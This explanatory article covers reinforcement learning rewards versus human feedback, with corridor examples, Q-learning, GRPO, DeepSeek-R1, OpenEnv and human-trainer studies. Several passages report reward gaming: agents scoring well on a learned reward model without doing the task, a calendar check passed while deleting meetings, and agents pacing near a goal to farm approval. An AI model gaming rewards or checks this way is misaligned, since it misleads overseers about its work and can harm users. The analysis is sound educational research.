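# Environment Rewards and Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning on Complex Tasks

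## What is a reward, and where can it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and, more recently, language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

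In most textbook cases, a computer calculates the reward from what happened, such as whether the game was won or the robot moved forward. A person can also supply the reward by watching the program and judging what it does. Both kinds of reward fit into the same equations, but they differ in how much information they carry, when they arrive and how they go wrong. These differences matter a great deal on complex tasks.

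### The loop of action and reward

The agent is the program that observes, acts and learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which usually includes even a robot's own motors and sensors.

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state sₜ, a description of the situation, and picks an action aₜ. One step later the environment returns a new state sₜ₊₁ and a reward rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number. A run therefore leaves a record of the form

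s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, s₂, a₂, r₃, …

A task is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

All the definitions use the same small example, a corridor of five cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1, the goal is cell 5, and the agent can step left or right (a left step in cell 1 leaves it where it is). Four steps to the right finish the task. In the version with environment rewards, entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0.

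The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in state s. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin in every cell". The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each step of delay shrinks a reward. With γ = 0.9, walking straight down the corridor from the start gives a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

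The choice of γ affects whether the agent learns to take the short route. Murphy (2024) works through a very similar grid at several values of γ in *Reinforcement Learning*. In the corridor, when γ = 0, only the final step from cell 4 has any value, so an agent in cells 1 to 3 gets no guidance. When γ = 1, every action in every cell is worth 1 under the best play, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later, so nothing favours right over left. Values in between favour the short route. Sutton and Barto set the γ = 1 problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping and never gets any faster. A common remedy is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze.

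Value is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from a given state under a given policy. The same idea applies to an action in a state:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

E stands for the average over all the chance involved, and Q assumes that the agent takes action a once and then goes back to following π. Here are the values in the corridor for two policies, with γ = 0.9:

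| Cell | Value if the agent always steps right | Value if the agent flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would achieve on average from that state:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

For the coin-flipping agent in cell 3, a step right is worth 0.64 and a step left 0.30, so their advantages are +0.17 and −0.17. For the agent that always steps right, the right step has an advantage of 0, since that agent would have taken it anyway. The advantage of a good move therefore depends on how well the agent already behaves.

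Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. The return formula gives a rough answer: a reward r that arrives k steps after an action adds γᵏ⁻¹r to the return that follows the action. If γ is 0.9 and the agent goes right, left, and then right four times, it reaches the goal in six steps and receives a reward of 1. The return after the pointless left step is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which is higher than the 0.59 after the sensible right step before it, because the left step came later. The agent cannot detect this mistake from a single run, so it needs a learning algorithm that compares many runs.

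In the human version of the corridor, a trainer's feedback replaces the reward of 1 at the goal. The trainer watches the screen and presses one of two buttons, good or bad, which the program records as +1 and −1. When the agent steps left, the trainer presses "bad" a moment later, so it is clear which action caused the −1. The meaning of the −1 is less clear, and different algorithms treat it as a reward to add into the return, an estimate of Q, or an advantage.

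### Who or what produces the number

The reward has to come from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto explain that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the same machine.

The most familiar source of reward is an outcome in a game or the physical world. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The reward there is the game's score, and points are very rare. For a walking robot, the reward might be the distance covered in each step.

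A programmer can also write a check that inspects the result, as is usual for language models that learn to do tasks. The research group Epoch AI describes a setup in which the model attempts a task and a grader, typically automated, scores the attempt. The grader may be a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. It may also be another language model that marks the attempt against a written rubric.

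Rewards can also come from people. A trainer can judge the agent while it acts, as in the corridor, or a rater can judge recordings afterwards. The formal framework allows both. Sutton and Barto suggest that a can-collecting robot might get a negative reward "when somebody yells at it".

The remaining source of reward is a model of a person. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the case where nobody has access to a true reward function r. The designers collect human feedback, train a network on it to estimate r, and let the agent maximise the estimate. Metz and colleagues argue that for many real problems, writing down a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. When the goal is a matter of taste, such as how a picture looks, a true reward may not exist.

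People are involved in all of these sources, since even the reward of 1 for cell 5 was somebody's decision, so it would be wrong to divide them into human and non-human ones. It is more useful to divide them by whether anyone judges the agent's behaviour as part of its learning. A trainer pressing a button does this, whereas a unit test runs without anyone judging the behaviour. A reward model belongs with the button because its numbers come from people's judgements of behaviour, even though a computer produces them. A language model with a rubric is harder to classify, because no person judges the attempt, yet the grading looks much more like judging than measuring.

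### People also write environment rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They wrote one, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the numbers. Human judgement had therefore shaped these rewards too, between training runs rather than during them.

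Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts a toy task in which an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they had intended. For example, if the agent gets as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for having eaten, it does best to stand by the water and drink.

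Booth and colleagues' explanation is that the experts tended to use the reward to rate how good each action was in each state, as a human trainer would when giving feedback. The algorithm instead adds up rewards over a whole run.

Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically work far better than the ones people write, but their quality varies enormously. In one round on a task where a robot arm must press a button, a language model wrote eight rewards that all ran without error. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Some of these systems ask people to choose between the resulting behaviours,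 and so use human feedback to select reward code.

### The forms of human feedback

People can give an agent feedback in several ways. In evaluative feedback, a person approves or disapproves of what the agent did, using a button, a score or a slider. In a preference comparison, a person sees two pieces of behaviour, such as a four-step and a six-step run down the corridor, and picks the better one. In a correction, a person indicates what the agent should have done instead, such as "in cell 3, go right". In an intervention, a person stops an action before it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which people block catastrophic actions and the agent learns from the blocks. A demonstration, where a person performs the whole task for the agent to copy, is a related method with its own literature.

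These forms differ in what the agent must still work out. From a "bad" in cell 3, the agent learns that stepping left was wrong and, because it has only two actions, that it should step right. With a hundred actions, a "bad" would rule out only one, whereas a correction would still identify the right action. A comparison of whole runs shows which run was better but not which step made the difference, so the agent still faces a milder form of the credit assignment problem. Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that the system requests. Silence could mean agreement if people can comment whenever they like, but it means nothing if they only answer questions.

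### Poor and flawless, rich and flawed

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes environment reward as "poor yet flawless" and human feedback as rich in information but flawed.

They use chess to illustrate how little information the reward carries. In the usual set-up, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate or any move that does not end the game. Suppose the agent blunders away its queen on move 12 and loses on move 40. The blunder receives 0, just like the sound moves around it, and the −1 arrives 28 moves later with nothing to connect it to the lost queen. The three possible results provide at most 1.6 bits of information for the entire game, whereas a teacher who pressed "good" or "bad" after each of the 40 moves could provide up to 40 bits.

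Knox and Stone describe the reward as flawless by definition because, together with the rules for how states follow one another, it determines which policies are optimal. The formal task has no other standard by which a +1 for winning could be wrong.

Rewards carry little information partly by design. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces or holding the centre, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and still lose. The reward should specify the goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents this as a trade-off that designers still face. A reward given only for success matches the goal but can be too rare to learn from, while extra rewards speed up learning but may lead the agent away from the goal.

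A human teacher watching a chess game has some idea of where a move leads, so a single press of a button can sum up consequences that lie far ahead. Knox and Stone point out that this feedback is delayed only by the time the teacher takes to judge the move and press the button. The teacher may not press often, but each press separates approved from disapproved behaviour. However, people make mistakes, accept low standards and get bored. I also think the signal is only as rich as the teacher's understanding of the game. If a queen sacrifice forces checkmate, an average player will see only a lost queen and wrongly press "bad".

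 Someone who cannot see where a move leads has little to convey about the long run, however often they press.

In early experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents that learned from human trainers did far better at first, but many of the agents that learned from coded reward later overtook them. However, performance in Mountain Car was measured by the coded reward itself, and a comparison of this kind can reveal errors in the trainers' feedback but not errors the designer made in writing the reward.

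"Flawless" therefore holds only relative to the formal task. This hardly matters in chess, where the rules define winning. Driving has no such rule, so researchers have written their own reward functions, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For nine published reward functions, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, so under those seven an agent that learned to set off and crash would count as better than one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues also calculated how rarely a car would have to crash before each reward favoured driving over staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, although one came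 from a racing game, where real-world safety is not a fair test.

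## How does an agent learn from environment rewards alone?

An agent without a teacher learns only from its own record of states, actions and rewards. It can use that record to estimate the value of each action, as in Q-learning, or to adjust its policy directly, as in policy gradient methods. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, but Q-learning makes it easier to see how a reward at the end of a task guides the first step.

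### Q-learning in the corridor

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins devised in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for every action in every state. The entry Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, which consists of the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes. With α = 1 it closes the whole gap, and the rule shortens to:

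Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

In the five-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and every entry starting at 0, the agent wanders until it steps from cell 4 into cell 5 and receives a reward of 1, so Q(4, right) becomes 1. Every earlier step in that run brought no reward and led to a cell whose entries were all 0, so no other entry changes.

Suppose that the agent walks straight to the goal in its later runs. In the second run, the step from cell 3 still brings no reward, but it now leads to a cell worth 1, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.9 × 1. In the third run the step from cell 2 leads to a cell worth 0.9, and so on. The entries for stepping right fill up from the goal backwards:

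| Successful runs so far | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After four successes the entries are correct. If the agent then steps left from cell 3, it records 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, which is less than the 0.9 for stepping right. An agent that picks the larger entry in each cell will take the short route.

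The goal was four steps away, and the first step gained value only on the fourth success. At this rate, a task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 successful runs before its first step gained any value. One way to speed this up is to have the agent store a run and replay its steps in reverse order, so that a single straight run fills in all four cells.

A step size of 1 works here because the corridor involves no chance. In a game with dice, it would replace each entry with the latest result, so designers choose a smaller value, such as 0.1, which averages results over many runs but slows learning. Video games have too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network estimates Q instead.

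### Finding the first reward

Before the first success, every update in the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore make the agent explore. A common rule is to take the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random action in, say, one step out of ten.

In the corridor, an agent that chooses each step by coin flip reaches the goal, four steps away, after 20 steps on average. If the goal were 40 steps away, it would take 1,640. A wrong step in the corridor only delays the agent. If a single wrong step ended the run, the same agent would succeed once in 16 runs with the goal four steps away, and about once in a million with the goal 20 steps away.

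Many tasks for language models resemble the unforgiving corridor. *h1* (2025), on training language models for longer tasks, treats such a task as a chain of steps with an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 10 steps in 35% of attempts, 50 steps in 0.5%, and 100 steps in about one attempt in 38,000. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) simulated a long task with a reward only at the end and needed over 12 million attempts to observe one success (*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*).

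One remedy is a curriculum, in which the agent practises short tasks before long ones. *h1* assumes in its model that reliability late in a task depends partly on skills that shorter tasks cannot train, so the practice tasks must keep getting longer.

Language models also start from a much better position than the coin-flipper. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text, which makes many useful actions likely. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works on language models only because pretraining already enables them to succeed on some attempts. When a task is too unlike ordinary text, developers add "mid-training" on examples closer to the task. This helps the model achieve its first successes, but exploration remains a largely unsolved problem.

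### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy gradient method changes the policy without first working out a table of values. The policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. After some runs, the algorithm moves θ a little way in the direction that raises the average return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

The term ∇ log πθ is the change in θ that would make the chosen action more likely. The algorithm multiplies it by the action's advantage Aₜ, so actions that did better than average become more likely and those that did worse become less likely.

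For the coin-flipping agent in cell 3, stepping right has an advantage of +0.17 and stepping left has an advantage of −0.17. A single parameter, θ, can set the agent's chance of stepping right through the formula 1/(1 + e^−θ). Starting θ at 0 makes that chance 50%. If the agent steps right, the gradient term is 0.5, so an update with a step size of 1 raises θ by 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085. If it steps left, the gradient term is −0.5 and the advantage is also negative, so θ again rises by 0.085. Either way, the chance of stepping right rises to about 52%.

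If the algorithm used the raw return instead of the advantage, a left step in a run that reached the goal would also become more likely, because its return was positive. Over many runs, right steps would still become more likely than left steps, since their returns are higher on average, but the updates would be much noisier.

The agent does not know the advantage and has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict the value of each state, then estimates the advantage from how much better the actual outcome was than the prediction. For a large language model, a second network of similar size requires a lot of extra memory and compute.

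### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for language models, does without the second network. The state is the text so far and each action is the next token. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average of their rewards serves as the prediction. The advantage of attempt i is:

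Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a maths problem and 2 pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success has more influence when successes are rarer.

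If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as the agent in the corridor learns nothing before its first success. The same happens if all 8 pass. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups of 16. Fu and colleagues point out that developers often deal with hard problems by generating far more attempts than they need and throwing many away.

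GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a passing solution contains a long detour, the detour gets +1.73 along with the useful steps. If an attempt starts correctly but fails because of an arithmetic mistake, the correct steps get −0.58 too. The algorithm can separate useful steps from unhelpful ones only by comparing many attempts. To prevent sudden large changes in the model, it limits how far one update can change the probability of a token and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

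Discounting does not help much on long attempts. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token attempt would shrink to about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its value by the first token. Removing the discount preserves the reward but gives up control over how far ahead the agent looks. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes measuring time by the information in the text instead of counting every token equally, so that the final reward does not shrink to almost nothing over a long attempt.

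### What agents have learned without human judges

The best-known early success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go, used only the results of games as its reward, and surpassed the best existing programs in all three. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Self-play also makes a first success easier to reach, because even a game between two bad players usually has a winner, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent.

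Reasoning tasks in language have no built-in win condition, so someone has to write a test for success. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this. The researchers applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on human-written reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

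The reward was the sum of the scores from two automatic checks. For maths problems, an accuracy check compared the model's final answer with the known answer, and for code, it ran the program against test cases. A format check required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers. Neither check measured the quality of the reasoning.

The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, its share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the share to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work, although it was not directly rewarded for checking.

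Guo and colleagues chose not to use a learned reward model for these tasks for two reasons. They found that in large-scale training, the agent tends to learn to score well on such a model without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computing power and complicate training. They acknowledge that a rule is much harder to write for a task like creative writing, and they used learned reward models for such tasks when training the final DeepSeek-R1.

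People still chose the questions and supplied the correct answers, and the model started with a 15.6% success rate. In 16 attempts at a problem of typical difficulty, it would nearly always have succeeded at least once and so had something to learn from. The reward then made rare good reasoning common, which differs from what AlphaZero achieved starting from random moves.

### At most one bit per attempt

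A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The exact amount depends on how predictable the result is. If a share p of attempts pass, the average information per result is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when 10% pass, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. As *bits per sample* points out, each attempt at a hard task takes more computation, and for most of training its result also carries less information.

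In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how much less information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Predicting the next token provides up to 16 bits per token at first and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of over 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would cut the information per token by another factor of 100.

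Rewards provide little information over a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's reasoning run, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. The true figure must be lower, because many results were predictable, so they carried less than one bit each.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers an explanation, which its author calls speculative, for how so little information can improve a model so much. Most of the bits in pretraining concern things that do not matter for the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas every bit of a pass or fail result is about success. In practice, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning. The essay points out that the imitation would work better if the number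 of bits were decisive.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained an add-on with 13 adjustable numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. With GRPO and a pass or fail reward, the model reached 91% on a set of school maths problems. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave 83%.

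The size of the gain on that test is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one comparison and 88% in another. The average over six maths tests, which is more informative, rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trained parameters and to 55% when all 7.6 billion were trainable. Thirteen parameters cannot hold much new mathematics, so I think the reward mostly drew out ability the model already had. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may also have included similar problems.

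The number of bits therefore sets an upper limit on what the reward can teach, and this limit matters most when a model doesn't already have the ability. Ord suspects that it also limits the breadth of what an agent learns, since reinforcement learning can produce an agent that is superhuman at Go but cannot play noughts and crosses. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from a model using 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are limited.

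### Partial credit

An agent can learn more from each attempt if it is rewarded for partial success. Fu and colleagues break one worked solution to each problem into intermediate results. They then divide each attempt into segments and reward each segment for the new results it reaches. This could favour an agent that collects intermediate results and never finishes, so an attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for all of them, whatever route it took. As long as the answer is reachable, the best policies are then the same as under a pass-or-fail reward.

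Their analysis shows why this matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has n intermediate results and the agent reaches each with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pass-or-fail update is proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, going from 10 results to 40 reduces this ratio by a factor of about 28, so the agent would need about 800 times as many attempts to average out the extra noise.

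They tested the method on artificial maths problems of adjustable length, with a small language model. The columns give the number of links between the given facts and the answer:

| Training | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Pass or fail reward | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Partial credit for each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Partial credit brought no benefit on short problems, but on longer ones the model learned almost nothing from the pass or fail reward. The improvement was less clear on real competition problems. After training on a general set of maths problems, the model trained with partial credit scored slightly lower than the pass or fail version on one competition and slightly higher on another. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem. Outside the simplest tasks, it needs a second language model to decide which intermediate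 results an attempt has reached, which is closer to judging than to running a test.

### Inside a training environment for agents

A maths problem needs only a question and an answer. An agent that carries out office work also needs something to work on, and a way to check what it did. OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face, gives such environments a common interface. Its Calendar Gym, which Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes, is a simulated calendar system with several users. Suppose the task is to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. A run goes as follows:

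1. The designer writes a scenario. According to Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment*, it includes the request to the agent, a file of starting data, and the checks that decide whether the agent succeeded.
2. A reset command starts the run and creates a separate database with its own users, calendars and permissions. Many agents can practise at once without affecting each other.
3. The agent asks for the list of tools. There are more than 25, including ones for listing calendars, creating events and changing permissions.
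4. The agent calls a tool and fills in the details, such as the calendar's identifier. The environment carries out the call and returns the result or an error message. The agent cannot look into other users' private calendars.
5. At the end, a database query counts the entries that make Alice a writer or owner of Bob's project calendar. The check passes if the count is exactly 1.

The check depends on the state of the database, so the agent can succeed by any sequence of calls that produces the required state. But this query checks only Alice's permission, so an agent that gave Alice access and also deleted Bob's meetings would pass unless the designer had added another check.

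Turing also gives an example in which a successful tool call earns 1 point and a failed one loses 0.5, with small adjustments for speed and choice of tool. If a designer added these rewards up over a run, finding the calendar and granting access in two calls would earn 2.3 points, while listing the calendars ten times would earn more than 10. The experts whom Booth and colleagues tested made the same mistake. A single reward for passing the final check avoids it but gives a sparser signal.

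Small changes to a task can make agents succeed much less often. Agents in the Calendar Gym succeeded 89% of the time when the request gave the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Among 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong details, and 23% used the wrong tool.

Software faults can also corrupt the reward. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model learned to paint by writing code. When the program that displayed the picture timed out, or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt received 0, as if the painting were bad. In the earlier group of 8 attempts with 2 passes, such a fault in one passing attempt would change its advantage from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model would learn to avoid a correct solution. The developer fixed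 this by leaving the affected attempts out of the group.

Before training can begin in an environment like this, skilled people have to program the tools, fill the database with plausible users and events, and write a request and a reliable check for each task. A shared interface saves some of this work by letting developers connect the same environment to different training systems. Once the environment is built, each attempt takes computing time but no human attention. That time can still be a serious obstacle. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks took too long to run.

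## What happens when human approval is treated as an ordinary reward?

The simplest way to learn from a human trainer is to run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm with each button press as the reward. Q-learning and policy gradient methods accept any stream of numbers as rewards, so they need no changes. But an agent that gives a lot of weight to distant rewards can earn more approval by never finishing the task.

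### Pacing in front of the goal

Suppose a lenient trainer watches the agent in the five-cell corridor. The trainer presses "good" (+1) whenever the agent steps towards the goal and presses nothing (0) when it steps back. Entering cell 5 still ends the run. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.9

while an agent that steps forward and back for ever gets

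1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

An agent that maximises its return will therefore never finish. Its best policy, with a return of about 51, is to walk to cell 4 and then move back and forth between cells 4 and 3, one step short of the goal. To make finishing the better choice, the trainer would have to give a reward equal to about 50 presses for entering cell 5. With γ = 1, the return from pacing is infinite, so no finite reward is big enough.

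Such a loop is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain. The coded reward of 1 for entering cell 5 does not create such a cycle, because every step in a loop earns 0. Coded rewards for progress can create one. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting on the return step what the agent earned on the way out.

Everything turns on the agent's choice in cell 4. The table compares the return from finishing at once with the best return after a step back:

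| Discount factor | Feedback for stepping back | Finish now | Step back first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 49.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.97 |

In this corridor, the agent finishes whenever γ is below about 0.62. With γ = 0 the problem disappears, because the agent considers only the next press for each action, which is +1 for stepping right and 0 otherwise, so it steps right in every cell.

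Punishment can also break the cycle. If the trainer gives −p for a step back, a forward step followed by a backward one is worth 1 − γp, so each lap loses reward once p exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.01. A single press of "bad" falls just short of that, so a lap still earns 0.01. The agent finishes anyway because finishing earns slightly more, but if the trainer left more than about 3% of the backward steps unpunished, pacing would again be the better policy.

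### Trainers praise more than they punish

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The robot had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, fill a tray and put it in the oven. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and a standard Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of γ = 0.75 learned from these rewards.

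On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing badly, so its progress cannot explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it right away. If so, a more responsive agent would receive more balanced feedback.

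Participants also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described this as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, when there was nothing to praise. They apparently wanted the robot to use that object next. The algorithm could not represent such a hint and treated it as a reward for what had just happened. If the robot had just put the flour back on the shelf, approval meant to direct it to the bowl would have raised the value of putting the flour back.

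All but one of the participants still managed to teach the task, at a discount factor that is low for coded rewards, where designers rarely go below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that every earlier project with human trainers had discounted unusually heavily, a pattern nobody had pointed out or explained before. Most had used factors between 0.7 and 0.9. One had used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead still shrank to about 13% of its value. TAMER, their own algorithm for human trainers, used 0.

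Their explanation is that trainers give so much praise that a positive reward cycle, a loop of behavior with a net gain in reward, is likely to exist somewhere, and a low discount factor keeps the agent from exploiting it. They went back to data from 27 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive the underpowered car in Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game had praised more than they punished.

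### Recorded trainers and live ones

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone had earlier named this the "positive circuits" problem and tested it on recorded feedback. For each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, they built a model that predicted the trainer's feedback for any action in any state. An agent then learned from each model at 15 discount factors, with 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps.

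With γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top before time ran out under all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. The agents had still learned, since for every model they collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each kept cycling through roughly the same states.

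However, the original trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0, which responds only to the latest feedback. They might have taught differently if they had seen the car going in circles. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment on the web, in which a simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it, and they chose their own strategy. A session ended after the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps.

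The agent kept updating its model of the trainer's feedback and revised its plan about 40 times between steps. This kept it close to the best policy for the feedback it had received, so any failure would come from the aim of maximising approval rather than from slow learning.

The 42 trainers in the analysis were spread over five discount factors, with 7 to 10 people at each. Success fell as γ rose. The share of agents that reached the water all five times was significantly lower at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, though not at γ = 0.7. Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's reward model for loops with a net gain and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83%. (The article's preview of its results puts this at 86.6%, and Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, put it at 66.7%, but only the 83% comes with a count.)

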